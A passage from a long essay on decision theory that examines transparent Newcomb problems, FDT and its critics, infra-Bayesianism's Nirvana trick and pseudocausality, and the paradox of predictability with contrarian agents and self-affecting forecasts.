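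The figure of $1,001,000 arises when the predictor tests "empty". It correctly foresees that the agent would take one box on seeing it empty, so it fills the box, and she takes both. The predictor has made no mistake, because she never receives the input it tested. So an agent who would take both boxes on seeing a full one can still come to see it, provided that the predictor tests only "empty" and she would take one box on seeing it empty. (A predictor that responds to her actual choice raises a further problem, because for one of the four policies no prediction would come true.)

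### Might she be the simulation?

If the predictor simulates the agent, even a two-boxer sees the full box, because her simulated copy sees it. We can then suppose without contradiction that she is looking at a million, as long as she might be the copy.

Neal used this kind of doubt to defend one-boxing in the original problem, and Dawn Drescher applies it to the transparent boxes. If the predictor simulates the agent once with a full box and once with an empty one, two of the three runs are simulations, so she puts the agent's chance of being a simulation at 2/3. Even a much smaller chance would justify taking one box, since doing so in the simulation multiplies the final payoff by 1,000. She concludes that followers of CDT and EDT would also take one box, but she isn't sure that either theory lets agents recognise that all their copies will choose alike.

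If a perfect predictor tests only "full", an agent who is certain that she will take both boxes and sees the million must be the simulation, because the real agent would be looking at an empty box. One defender of FDT argued similarly that a person's decision settles whether she is real or merely hypothetical. When a reader quoted this argument, Schwarz replied in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical.

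Leong also thinks that people who say the agent could be in the simulation are confused. To predict someone's choice, we may need to simulate only the parts of her mind that make decisions, without the rest of what makes her who she is. His own method works either way. A driver could calculate d(2) from a program's source code without creating anyone who seems to be in town.

### Can we reason about the impossible situation itself?

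Nesov objected to Leong's assumption that anyone in a situation can conclude that it is possible. If we can reason about an impossible situation, we can reason about the agents in it, and they may be unable to tell that it is impossible. An agent who always concludes that her situation is possible will be wrong in the impossible ones. These mistakes can matter because a predictor in the real world may act on what she would do in those situations.

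On this view, the driver can consider what the refuser does in town without first replacing the town with an input. Nesov found it misleading to call the question meaningless and then offer a way to answer a technical restatement of it.

Leong replied that all impossible situations are logically equivalent, since anything follows from each of them. An agent who responded to the situation itself would therefore have to respond to all of them in the same way, even across different problems. But an agent can respond differently to different inputs, such as "the town, after a perfect driver's prediction" and "a full box, after a perfect predictor's forecast". Nesov answered that the limitation applies only to an agent who both treats all logically equivalent descriptions alike and has lost track of where they came from. No general method can decide whether two descriptions are equivalent, so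 no agent can fully treat equivalent descriptions alike.

They returned to the question after *A Short Note on UDT*. Nesov now agreed that something was wrong with the hitchhiker problem as Leong understood it, and thought that UDT couldn't handle it either. But he suspected that people usually treat the desert and the town as separate scenes, so we can set up either one regardless of what happens in the other. An agent could then be in town, remember that the driver expected her not to pay and didn't take her there, and still decide whether to pay.

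Leong objected that such an agent could work out that her memory was impossible. To keep reasoning, she might need a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't entail every statement. He suspected there are several ways to construct one and saw no obvious reason to prefer any one of them. Some agents also couldn't use such a logic, whereas every real agent responds to inputs.

Nesov granted that inputs are easier to describe but thought they make unexpected examples harder to reason about. He also worried that if we use observations only to look up an act in a table, we throw away the information they give us about the world. Leong replied that the observations aren't an arbitrary index, because any agent who can be in town takes o₂ to mean that she is in town, and we use the same o₂ to ask about agents who can't be there.

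The two approaches make little difference to the driver, who leaves the refuser behind under either. Leong's is more definite because it gives an answer for any agent with a decision algorithm, however confused that agent would be in town. But it only specifies what the driver should calculate, not how an agent who receives the input ought to respond.

### Once the full box is in view

An agent who sees the million may accept every figure in the table and still ask why she shouldn't take the extra $1,000. Schwarz thinks she should take it. He supports this with a case in which a blackmailer demands $1 to keep quiet about an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are much less likely to receive such a demand. Schwarz calls this insane because the demand has already arrived, and a life without it "isn't on the table".

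He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible. He also assumes that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone else. The case requires a fallible blackmailer, because a perfect one who targets only people who would pay never sends a demand to anyone who would refuse.

One of Schwarz's readers objected that nearly all the situations in which followers of FDT do worse are logically impossible. Schwarz replied that he had meant all the predictors in his examples to be fallible, so the situations can occur. The reader had anticipated this reply and argued that if the predictors are fallible, these situations are less likely than those in which followers of FDT do better, so FDT still does better overall.

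Their disagreement is clear if the transparent predictor is 99% accurate. People who always take one box leave with $990,000 on average, and people who always take both leave with $11,000. But among people who see a full box, those who take both get $1,001,000 and those who take one get $1,000,000. Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. He would rather compare theories over a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them, but admits he can't prove this is the better test.

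He also describes a case where he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT does better. You are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make your life miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having the child, and its followers lead worse lives than followers of CDT.

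The same reader tried making the link between father and child certain. If a follower of FDT then decided against having children, her decision would be incompatible with her own existence. But her father must have reasoned about his father the same way, and so on back through the family. If the line had a first member, he had no such reason to have a child, so none of his descendants would exist. The reader concluded that the perfect version is inconsistent, but Schwarz meant only the fallible version.

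### The bomb in the left box

According to *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), much of the criticism of FDT centres on recommendations that MacAskill finds implausible. His best-known example is Bomb, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will slowly burn to death.

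A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict which box the agent would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and otherwise kept Left empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

CDT and EDT recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because an agent whose algorithm returns "Left" will almost certainly find no bomb and save $100. MacAskill argues that FDT's recommendation violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest payoff.

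*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* gives another example. While everyone is deeply asleep, a predictor with 99.9% accuracy forecasts whether you would painfully cut off your own leg thirty years after waking. It wakes you only if it predicts that you would. FDT recommends cutting off the leg, although by then you have been awake for thirty years and gain nothing by it.

Suppose that burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing D dollars. A policy of taking Left then costs D × 10⁻²⁴ dollars on average, and a policy of taking Right costs $100, so Left is the better policy if D is less than 10²⁶. An agent who thinks no sum of money could compensate for burning to death should choose the policy of taking Right, even by FDT's standards.

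MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated agent sees a bomb in Left, and one commenter on his essay worked through both possibilities. If the simulation sees no bomb, it takes Left, and the real agent finds a bomb there only if the predictor has made her rare mistake. The best policy is then to take Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one, so UDT also recommends Right when the agent sees a bomb. The objection therefore works only if the simulation sees the bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) rewrites the case so that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

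*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) derives the same requirement from the note. A note written before the simulation can't tell the agent whether there is a bomb, because the bomb depends on the simulation's result and the note's contents can't. To make the note informative, the predictor has to consider how the agent would respond to it. She then leaves both the note and the bomb if the agent would take Right, and neither if the agent would take Left.

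If the simulation does see a bomb, the agent may wonder whether she is the simulation. The commenter thought that this wouldn't lead a selfish person to take Left, because Left kills her if she is real and her choice makes no difference to her if she is simulated, since the simulation ends as soon as she chooses. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and doesn't specify which person in them is "me".

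Another reader replied that even a selfish person would have wanted to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter pointed out that she hadn't bound herself, and the reader agreed that Right would then be rational. By the same reasoning, this selfish person would take both transparent boxes, so the simulation argument for one-boxing works only for agents who care what happens to the real participant.

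### Best policy or best act?

Demski, replying to MacAskill, compares the agent in Bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. The gambler now knows how the dice fell, but that doesn't show that he bet badly. Demski judges a choice by its expected utility under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent learns anything. He adds that a decision problem should always come with a well-specified procedure for putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do under that procedure. In Bomb, the procedure almost never puts someone who takes Left in front of a bomb.

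MacAskill objects that judging by earlier probabilities gives absurd advice. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus. By your earlier probabilities, avocado is the better choice. Demski replies that we should compare policies rather than individual acts, and that "take whichever I turn out to like" beats "take avocado regardless", even by the earlier probabilities. Following the best policy usually leads to the same act as updating on what you have learned. The two differ when a predictor has responded to the policy, as with the transparent boxes.

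MacAskill can still reply to the gambler comparison that a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the agent in Bomb can still take Right and live. Defenders of FDT need to explain why a policy that was best beforehand should govern a choice she is still free to make.

MacAskill thinks FDT is about which decision procedure is best to have, while CDT and EDT are about which act is right. He suggests using CDT for both questions and accepting that the answers can differ. On his view, it may be right to be the sort of person who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, even though defecting is the right act. He says something similar about blackmail and the hitchhiker. Demski instead wants the best procedure to follow the best policy, and the best policy to consist of the best acts. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) likewise describe a case where they consider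 the optimal act to be causally dominated, meaning that some other act has better effects whatever the state of the world.

An agent could avoid the conflict by binding herself in advance. In Dawn Drescher's version, she can deposit $1,001 before she sees the transparent boxes, and she gets it back only if she takes one box. Once she has made the deposit, taking both boxes gains her $1,000 and costs her $1,001, so even a follower of CDT would take one. With a perfect predictor, an agent who foresees her own later choice expects $1,000,000 if she makes the deposit and $1,000 if she declines. Drescher thinks EDT then recommends the deposit, though she is unsure whether this way of planning fits the usual definitions.

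*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* treats FDT's advice as a general commitment of this kind. The agent resolves now to do whatever it would have been good to bind herself to do. On this view, someone who takes the bomb honors her past self's commitment, with terrible consequences, and the essay doesn't need to claim that taking it is rational. The essay grants that whether anyone could keep the commitment in front of a live bomb is a question about human psychology. The closest academic theory it identifies is Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which it summarizes as doing what you would have bound yourself to do.

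*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares Bomb to ransomware. A criminal encrypts a company's data only if he predicts that it will pay $100 for its return. A company with a policy of never paying is almost always left alone, but in the rare case where he wrongly predicts that it will pay, the policy requires it to accept a large loss. Critics judge the policy by that case, while defenders judge it by all cases. The essay expresses doubt that the word "rational" settles who is right.

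All these losses require a predictor who can err. If the predictor in Bomb is perfect, seeing a bomb in Left is a conditionally consistent situation, and only agents who would pay the $100 are compatible with it. Anyone who would take Left finds it empty, so no one burns by following FDT's advice. Demski makes the related point that Bomb requires either a predictor that might fail or an agent who faces a logically impossible decision.

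A perfect predictor doesn't remove the conflict in the transparent-box problem, because the agents who see the full box are the ones with the best policy, and they still have to leave $1,000 behind. A critic can tell them to take the $1,000, but if the predictor is perfect, nobody who sees a full box ever does.

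## Can worlds in which the prediction fails be kept and made harmless?

The methods described so far never build a world that contains a wrong prediction. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision under uncertainty developed by Vanessa Kosoy and a researcher who writes as Diffractor, keeps such worlds. The agent considers cases in which it contradicts the predictor, but these carry so large a reward that they never affect its choice. Kosoy's claim on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the theory "basically solves all the paradoxes", including Newcomb's problem, is nearly right, but the basic method fails when the boxes are transparent and the predictor is perfect.

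### Judging a policy by its worst case

The theory began with a problem about learning. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the world, and guarantees about its performance usually assume that one of these descriptions is true. But an agent that is a small part of the world can't hold a complete description of it. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) therefore lets the agent believe only that the world has some property, such as "every other bit is 0", and leave everything else open.

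The agent has no probabilities for what it leaves open, so it judges each policy by the hypothesis under which that policy does worst. Its rule is

π* = argmax_π min_h EU(π, h),

where EU(π, h) is the expected utility of policy π if hypothesis h is true. Diffractor and Kosoy give the name "Murphy" to whatever selects the worst hypothesis.

This pessimism can greatly reduce an agent's reward. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* includes an experiment, with no predictor, in which agents repeatedly choose between two levers. In risky worlds, the lever that usually gives more reward sometimes loses 1,000. When 99% of worlds were safe, the worst-case agent typically fell 39.6 short of the best policy, while a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs fell 0.4 short. When 99% were risky, both agents fell 9.6 short, while a Bayesian agent that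 wrongly expected safe worlds fell 609.6 short.

### Infinite reward for a contradiction

These hypotheses describe how the world responds to acts, whereas a predictor responds to a policy. Diffractor and Kosoy handle this with what they call the Nirvana trick. They write one hypothesis for each policy that the predictor might foresee. Each hypothesis fixes the prediction in advance, and the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true. If the agent's act ever contradicts the fixed prediction, the agent enters "Nirvana", an outcome with infinite reward.

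In Newcomb's problem there are two policies and two hypotheses.

| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box alone | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. Without the trick, the two infinite cells would hold $0 and $1,001,000, so the worst case of one-boxing would be $0 and the agent would take both boxes.

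The agent doesn't pursue the infinite reward. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020), which develops the mathematics, requires every policy to have at least one hypothesis under which Nirvana never occurs. The worst case is always one of these hypotheses, so no policy gains from a mere chance of Nirvana.

A large finite reward would not always be enough. Suppose a false prediction costs the agent $1,000,000, and the agent has only a one-in-a-million chance of contradicting it. The reward would have to exceed a trillion dollars to make up for the loss. Diffractor and Kosoy also consider a version in which the agent receives the maximum ordinary reward forever in Nirvana. They find it mathematically neater, but it covers fewer problems.

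The infinite version also requires deterministic policies. If the agent's policy were random, the agent would have some chance of contradicting any definite prediction, so its expected reward would be infinite under every hypothesis. Diffractor and Kosoy instead treat randomising as an action. The agent sends a request to a random number generator in its environment and responds to the result.

In a later comment on the introduction, one of its two authors conceded that the trick had begun as a "weird hack that happens to work", but said that it now follows naturally from the most elegant form of the mathematics.

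### How this differs from EDT

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022), an informal guide to the theory, objected that the method looked like EDT with zero probability assigned to wrong predictions. The author agreed that the two coincide in Newcomb's problem, but replied that they differ in counterfactual mugging.

In that problem, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if and only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, followers of CDT and EDT both keep their $100.

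Before the toss, an infra-Bayesian agent compares policies by their worst cases. If the predictor foresaw payment, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. If the predictor foresaw refusal, paying on heads contradicts the prediction, so the policy has infinite value. The worst case for paying is therefore $4,950. The worst case for refusing is $0, so the agent prefers to pay.

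The agent still prefers to pay after seeing heads, because its way of updating keeps a record of what it stood to gain on tails. A hypothesis is stored as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a weight and b is a fixed amount of value. The pair gives a payoff f the value

λE_μ[f] + b.

When the coin lands heads, the agent drops the tails histories from μ and adds their expected value to b. If the predictor predicted that the agent would pay, b becomes $5,000, and paying subtracts 0.5 × $100, which again gives $4,950. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that an agent that updates this way always ranks its remaining options as it would have at the start. It therefore acts like a UDT agent, even though it updates on what it sees.

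### A false prediction that never comes to light

With transparent boxes, the predictor again tests how the agent would respond to a full box. The table lists what each policy does on seeing a full box, then on seeing an empty one.

| Policy | Foresaw one if full | Foresaw both if full, one if empty | Foresaw both in either case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One / one | $1,000,000 | $0 | Infinite | $0 |
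| One / both | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both / one | Infinite | $0 | Infinite | $0 |
| Both / both | Infinite | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Against a perfect predictor, an agent with the policy "one / both" would leave with $1,000,000. But suppose the predictor predicted that this agent would take both boxes in either case. The second box is then empty, and the agent takes both, as predicted. The prediction about the full box is false, but the agent never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction.

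"One / both" therefore ties with "both / both", and the agent gets no credit for being willing to leave $1,000 behind. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) adds that such an agent will learn to expect an empty box whatever its policy.

Parfit's hitchhiker raises the same difficulty. If the driver wrongly predicts that the hitchhiker will refuse to pay, he leaves her in the desert, where she can't prove him wrong by paying. Paying and refusing both have a worst case of minus 1,000,000.

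The trick does work with some other perfect predictors. One example is a blackmailer who sends a demand only to people he expects to pay. If he falsely expects a refuser to pay, the demand arrives and she proves him wrong by refusing. In general, according to *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, the trick works when the agent should make a bad situation worse so that it never arises, but fails when the agent should make a good situation worse so that it can arise.

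The result also depends on which input the predictor tests. Suppose it tests the agent's response to an empty box and fills the box if the agent would take only that box. A false prediction of two-boxing then puts an empty box in front of the agent, who can contradict the prediction by taking only the empty box. The infra-Bayesian agent correctly chooses to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full, the policy that earned $1,001,000 in the earlier table of four policies.

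### Pseudocausality

The condition that separates these cases is called pseudocausality. Informally, what happens to the agent must not depend on what it would do in a situation that has probability zero. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* defines a problem as pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that every policy leading only to histories in which π* would have acted the same way is also optimal.

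Newcomb's problem passes. The optimal policy is to take one box, and a two-boxer's history always contains an act that this policy forbids.

The transparent problem has two optimal policies, "one / both" and "one / one", and each fails the test. An agent with "both / both" sees an empty box and takes both boxes, as an agent with "one / both" would, but gets only $1,000. An agent with "both / one" sees an empty box and takes only that box, as an agent with "one / one" would, and gets nothing.

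*Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* presents pseudocausality as the theory's condition for a fair problem. Pseudocausality is formally defined, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares's notion of fairness. But it excludes the transparent problem, where the payoff depends only on the agent's policy and followers of FDT get the million. A defender of FDT could reasonably say that pseudocausality identifies the problems where the Nirvana trick works, and that the problems it excludes are still fair.

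The theory also restricts predictors that look far ahead. In a repeated Newcomb problem, the predictor may make filling today's box conditional on foreseeing one-boxing for the next 100 rounds, but not forever, because a change of policy in the arbitrarily distant future would then change today's box. The proof in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* that a best policy exists depends on this restriction.

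### Four repairs

The simplest repair is to let the predictor wrongly fill or empty the box with probability ε. If it falsely predicted two-boxing, the agent still has a chance ε of seeing a full box and contradicting the prediction. Any positive chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so the worst case now comes from the true prediction. When ε is 1%, "one / both" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, and "both / both" is worth $11,000. Leong's fallible driver also relied on a small error, but there the error was meant to make it meaningful to ask what a refuser would do in town.

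We can also put the randomness in the agent. Suppose the agent occasionally does the opposite of what it intends, and the predictor knows when this will happen. The predictor now predicts what the agent will intend. If it wrongly predicts that the agent will intend to take both boxes, then on those occasions it expects the agent to take only one, and it fills that box. The agent sees the full box and intends to take only that one, which contradicts the prediction even though the agent ends up taking both.

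*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* offers another repair that leaves the predictor perfect. As ε shrinks towards zero, the false hypothesis stays infinitely good for "one / both", then drops to $1,000 when ε reaches zero. The theory removes this jump by letting a hypothesis mark an event as possible even though its probability is zero. Seeing the full box then has an infinitesimal probability, written 0⁺, which is enough to keep the false prediction out of the worst case.

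Finally, we can drop fixed predictions and infinite rewards, and directly assign each policy the outcomes it would lead to. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that we can translate between this description and the one with infinitesimal probabilities, and that if there is only one way the world might respond to policies, the agent chooses exactly as UDT recommends. But this description assigns each policy a consistent outcome, much as the world program W(π) did. It solves the transparent problem by leaving out the failed predictions that the Nirvana trick was meant to make harmless.

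All these results assume that the agent starts with the right description of the problem. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls this "cheating, in a sense", and says the more interesting question is whether an agent could learn the right description from repeated play.

### Contradictions as missing probability

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* replaces the infinite reward with a loss of zero. The agent tries to minimise its loss, which runs from 0 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. When the agent's act contradicts the prediction, the history ends and its probability is dropped from the calculation. A contradiction therefore adds no loss, which makes it as good as the best outcome but no better.

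In the termite problem, suppose that the chance of termites is 1%, that termites bring a loss of 1, and that paying the blackmailer brings a loss of 0.001. An agent who pays has these expected losses:

- If the predictor foresaw payment, 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.01099.
- If the predictor foresaw refusal, 0. With no termites, no letter comes. With termites, the letter comes and she contradicts the prediction by paying.

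Her worst case is 0.01099. An agent who refuses has an expected loss of 0.01 under either prediction, so refusing is better, as it was under FDT.

The milder treatment weakens the repair for transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor fills the box with probability ε even when it foresees two-boxing. In a single round, "one / both" and "both / both" still tie, with a worst-case loss of about 0.999 × (1 − ε), because a small chance of a contradiction removes only a little of the loss. But over n rounds, a false prediction survives only if the agent never sees a full box, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, this probability is below 1% after 500 rounds. As the number of rounds grows, the worst-case average loss of "one / both" approaches 0.001, while that of "both / both" does not change.

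A theorem extends this to every problem that satisfies pseudocausality. As the agent gives more weight to later rounds, the lowest loss it can guarantee approaches the lowest loss possible in the real problem. The theorem doesn't cover transparent boxes with a perfect predictor. Repetition doesn't help there because a false prediction of two-boxing can leave the box empty in every round.

FDT recommends the best policy in all the essay's examples, including that one. The essay describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to FDT, with the advantage that it can run as code in an agent that learns.

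### A working agent

The paper with the two levers, from May 2026, also tested an infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem. The open box holds $1, and the closed box holds $10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The predictor is the one described earlier, which has accuracy α and reads the agent's probability p of taking one box. The agent's expected payoff in dollars is as follows, with the probability of a one-boxing forecast in square brackets:

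10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

Raising p from 0 to 1 changes the expected payoff by 20α − 11, so one-boxing is better when the accuracy α is above 0.55. At 0.55, every policy has an expected payoff of $5.50. In simulations averaged over 1,000 rounds, the agent consistently chose the best policy.

The paper calls the predictor "perfect" when α is 1, but even then it matches only the agent's rate of one-boxing, so the experiment never includes a predictor that is guaranteed to be right about each act. This doesn't change the best policy, because the predictor is always right about an agent that always takes one box.

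The experiment also doesn't test the Nirvana trick. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn and can calculate the value of each policy directly. The paper claims that its agent takes one box "for the correct reason", whereas EDT misrepresents the problem's causal structure. But EDT has the same threshold, both here and with the usual payoffs, so we can't distinguish the two theories by the agent's choices in this experiment.

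## When is there no consistent world, or more than one?

The Nirvana trick works only if, for each policy, at least one prediction would come true. No prediction comes true for an agent who learns the prediction and always does the opposite. An agent who always does what was predicted poses a different problem, because every prediction about her comes true.

Suppose the predictor reveals a prediction p, and the agent responds with the act r(p). The prediction is right only if

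p = r(p).

A prediction that satisfies this equation is a fixed point of r. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) arrives at the same equation for any act that depends on a prediction of it. With two possible acts, 0 and 1, there are four possible response functions r.

| Agent | Act if told "0" | Act if told "1" | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
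| Always does 0 | 0 | 0 | "0" |
| Always does 1 | 1 | 1 | "1" |
| Conformist | 0 | 1 | Both |
| Contrarian | 1 | 0 | Neither |

Ismael (2019) points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that a machine answering questions about itself can have no consistent answer, or more than one. If we ask it whether the answer it is about to display is "no", both "yes" and "no" would be false. If we ask whether the answer it is about to display is "yes", either would be true, so the machine can display either.

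### Boxes filled according to the actual choice

In the transparent-box problems so far, the predictor tested how the agent would respond to seeing a particular thing, usually a full box. Suppose it instead fills the second box if and only if the agent will actually take one box. We can read Wolfgang Schwarz's statement of the problem this way. The agent can tell from the box what the predictor foresaw, so her policy is a way of responding to the prediction.

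| If full / if empty | Consistent worlds | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One / one | Box full, she takes one | $1,000,000 |
| Both / both | Box empty, she takes both | $1,000 |
| One / both | Box full and she takes one, or box empty and she takes both | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Both / one | None | None |

The agent with "one / both" is a conformist. Her policy and the predictor's rule are consistent with two worlds, so her payoff depends on a further rule for choosing between them. If the predictor fills the box whenever it can do so without being wrong, she gets $1,000,000. If it leaves the box empty whenever it can, she gets $1,000. If it fills the box with probability s, her expected payoff is s × $1,000,000 + (1 − s) × $1,000.

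The earlier predictors had such a rule built in. A predictor that tests the response to a full box puts this agent in the world with the million, while one that tests the response to an empty box puts her in the world without it. An agent who doesn't know which rule the predictor uses does better to take one box whatever she sees, because she then gets the million under every rule.

For the contrarian policy "both / one", there is nothing to select. If the box is full, she takes both, so it should have been empty. If it is empty, she takes one, so it should have been full. We can't assign this policy a payoff, not even a bad one, so we can't pose the problem to an agent who has it. A predictor that forecasts only the response to a full box avoids this, because it can leave the box empty and still be right about what she would have done. (Some game theorists apply a similar test to games and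 discard outcomes that players would avoid if they foresaw them.)

Giving an agent infinite reward ("Nirvana") for contradicting a prediction doesn't help either. The contrarian contradicts both predictions, so she would receive infinite reward under every hypothesis, and an infra-Bayesian agent would rank her policy above all others.

### The paradox of predictability

A contrarian is easy to build. Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light that takes in a prediction of which light it will flash, then flashes the other. The box needs no free will or chance to do this. But if the universe is deterministic, someone who knew the laws and the complete state of the world should be able to work out which light the box will flash. Philosophers call this conflict the paradox of predictability.

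*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) gives a version in which the predictor keeps its prediction secret. A chooser cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any difference between her options. She knows everything the predictor knows about her and has time to work out what it implies. If this information implied that she would choose a certain option, she would realise this and choose another. So the information must either be partly false or imply nothing about her choice. Keeping the prediction secret is therefore not enough, because the predictor also needs information that she doesn't know it has.

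Scriven concluded that determinism doesn't imply predictability, even in principle. Rummens and Cuypers think he confused what the information implies with what the predictor can deduce and act on. In their version, the predictor must write down 0 or 1 at a set time, and the contrarian then reads it and does the opposite. Suppose the predictor finds no correct answer and writes 0 by default, so the contrarian does 1. An observer outside the universe, whose predictions have no effects inside it, could foresee both events, so the information implies what the contrarian will do.

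The predictor inside the universe can also know that it will write 0 and that the contrarian will then do 1. If it wrote 1 instead, the contrarian would do 0. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, adds that such a predictor can hold the correct prediction in its memory, as a physical event like any other. But it can't reveal the prediction without making it false. Faster computers don't help, because the contrarian responds to whatever the predictor finally writes.

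The paradox therefore rules out only predictors that must reveal a true prediction to every agent, including contrarians, and predictors whose predictions contrarians can always work out for themselves. It doesn't refute determinism, and *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable.

It also doesn't rule out the predictors in most of the earlier problems. In Newcomb's original problem, the closed box hides the prediction from the agent, although an agent who could simulate the predictor and then do the opposite would recreate Scriven's version. Parfit's driver can predict correctly even with a contrarian hitchhiker, because he can predict that she will refuse to pay and leave her in the desert.

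There is still some dispute about why a perfect predictor and a contrarian can't meet. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst describes a meeting in which the predictor forecasts what the contrarian device will do, and the device receives the forecast and works properly. If all this happens, the forecast logically cannot be right. But Dorst asks what would stop a predictor inside the universe from learning the laws and the state of the world and calculating correctly.

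Ismael answers that a predictor inside the universe can never know enough. The past events it knows about determine the future only if nothing else exists that could interfere, and no collection of particular facts establishes that. Relativity adds another obstacle, because influences that haven't had time to reach the predictor may still reach the device before it acts.

Dorst replies that the predictor could guess that it had missed nothing. If the guess were right, the contradiction would return, even if the predictor didn't know it was right. Dorst prefers the view that laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens. On that view, what the device does helps determine what the laws are, so a predictor that is about to be proved wrong can't have had the right laws. Dorst acknowledges that this explanation requires a theory of time on which the future doesn't exist yet.

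For a decision problem, we don't have to settle this dispute. We can stipulate that the predictor has any knowledge we like, but no stipulation can make its prediction true if a working contrarian has received it.

Other agents can receive true predictions. Alvin Goldman suggested that in some deterministic universe, a man might read a complete and correct book about his own life without making any of it false. Rummens and Cuypers reply that every passage that affects him would have to be a fixed point, meaning that it remains true given how he responds to reading it. They don't rule this out but consider it a "quirky exception".

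### Published forecasts

Economists face the same problem when a published forecast changes what people do. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls, asked whether such a forecast could still be correct. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a correct forecast exists if the outcome is a bounded and continuous function of the forecast (Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*).

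When the forecast is a single number, we can see why without the full theorem. Let P be the vote share a pollster publicly forecasts for a candidate, and R(P) the share the candidate then gets. Both lie between 0 and 1. If P is 0, R(P) − P can't be negative, and if P is 1, it can't be positive. If R has no jumps, the difference must be zero at some value of P, and a forecast of that value comes true.

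Suppose the candidate would get 65% if nobody published a forecast, but she loses half a point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. If the pollster publishes 65%, she gets 57.5%. If the pollster publishes 60%, she gets 60%. So the pollster can publish a correct forecast by accounting for its effect on the vote.

Scriven objected that voters may react suddenly when the forecast crosses 50%, because the predicted winner changes there. For example, a candidate might have 55% support, but voters who make up 10% of the electorate would switch to her opponent if a forecast had her winning. She would then get 45% if the forecast were above 50% and 55% otherwise, so no forecast would be correct. If only 3% would switch, a forecast of 52% would come true. Scriven thought it "highly plausible" that such jumps sometimes occur, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

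A correct forecast may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster would have to know the function R, which depends on how far people believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, there may be no statistically correct public prediction unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

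A predictor that must answer "0" or "1" can't use continuity, because there is nothing between the two. A predictor that forecasts a probability can also give any value in between. Suppose it announces the probability x that the agent will do 1, and a contrarian agent responds by doing 1 with probability 1 − x. The forecast is correct if x = 1 − x, so the predictor can truthfully announce 1/2.

Scriven denied that a predictor can defeat the contrarian by forecasting probabilities. If the predictor concludes that the contrarian will choose from the first half of the options r% of the time, he said, the contrarian can choose from it (100 − r)% of the time. But when r is 50, this rule makes the forecast true. To falsify every forecast, the contrarian needs a rule with a jump, such as always choosing from the first half if r is at most 50 and never choosing from it otherwise. If the contrarian's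 chances instead change smoothly with the forecast, some forecast will be correct.

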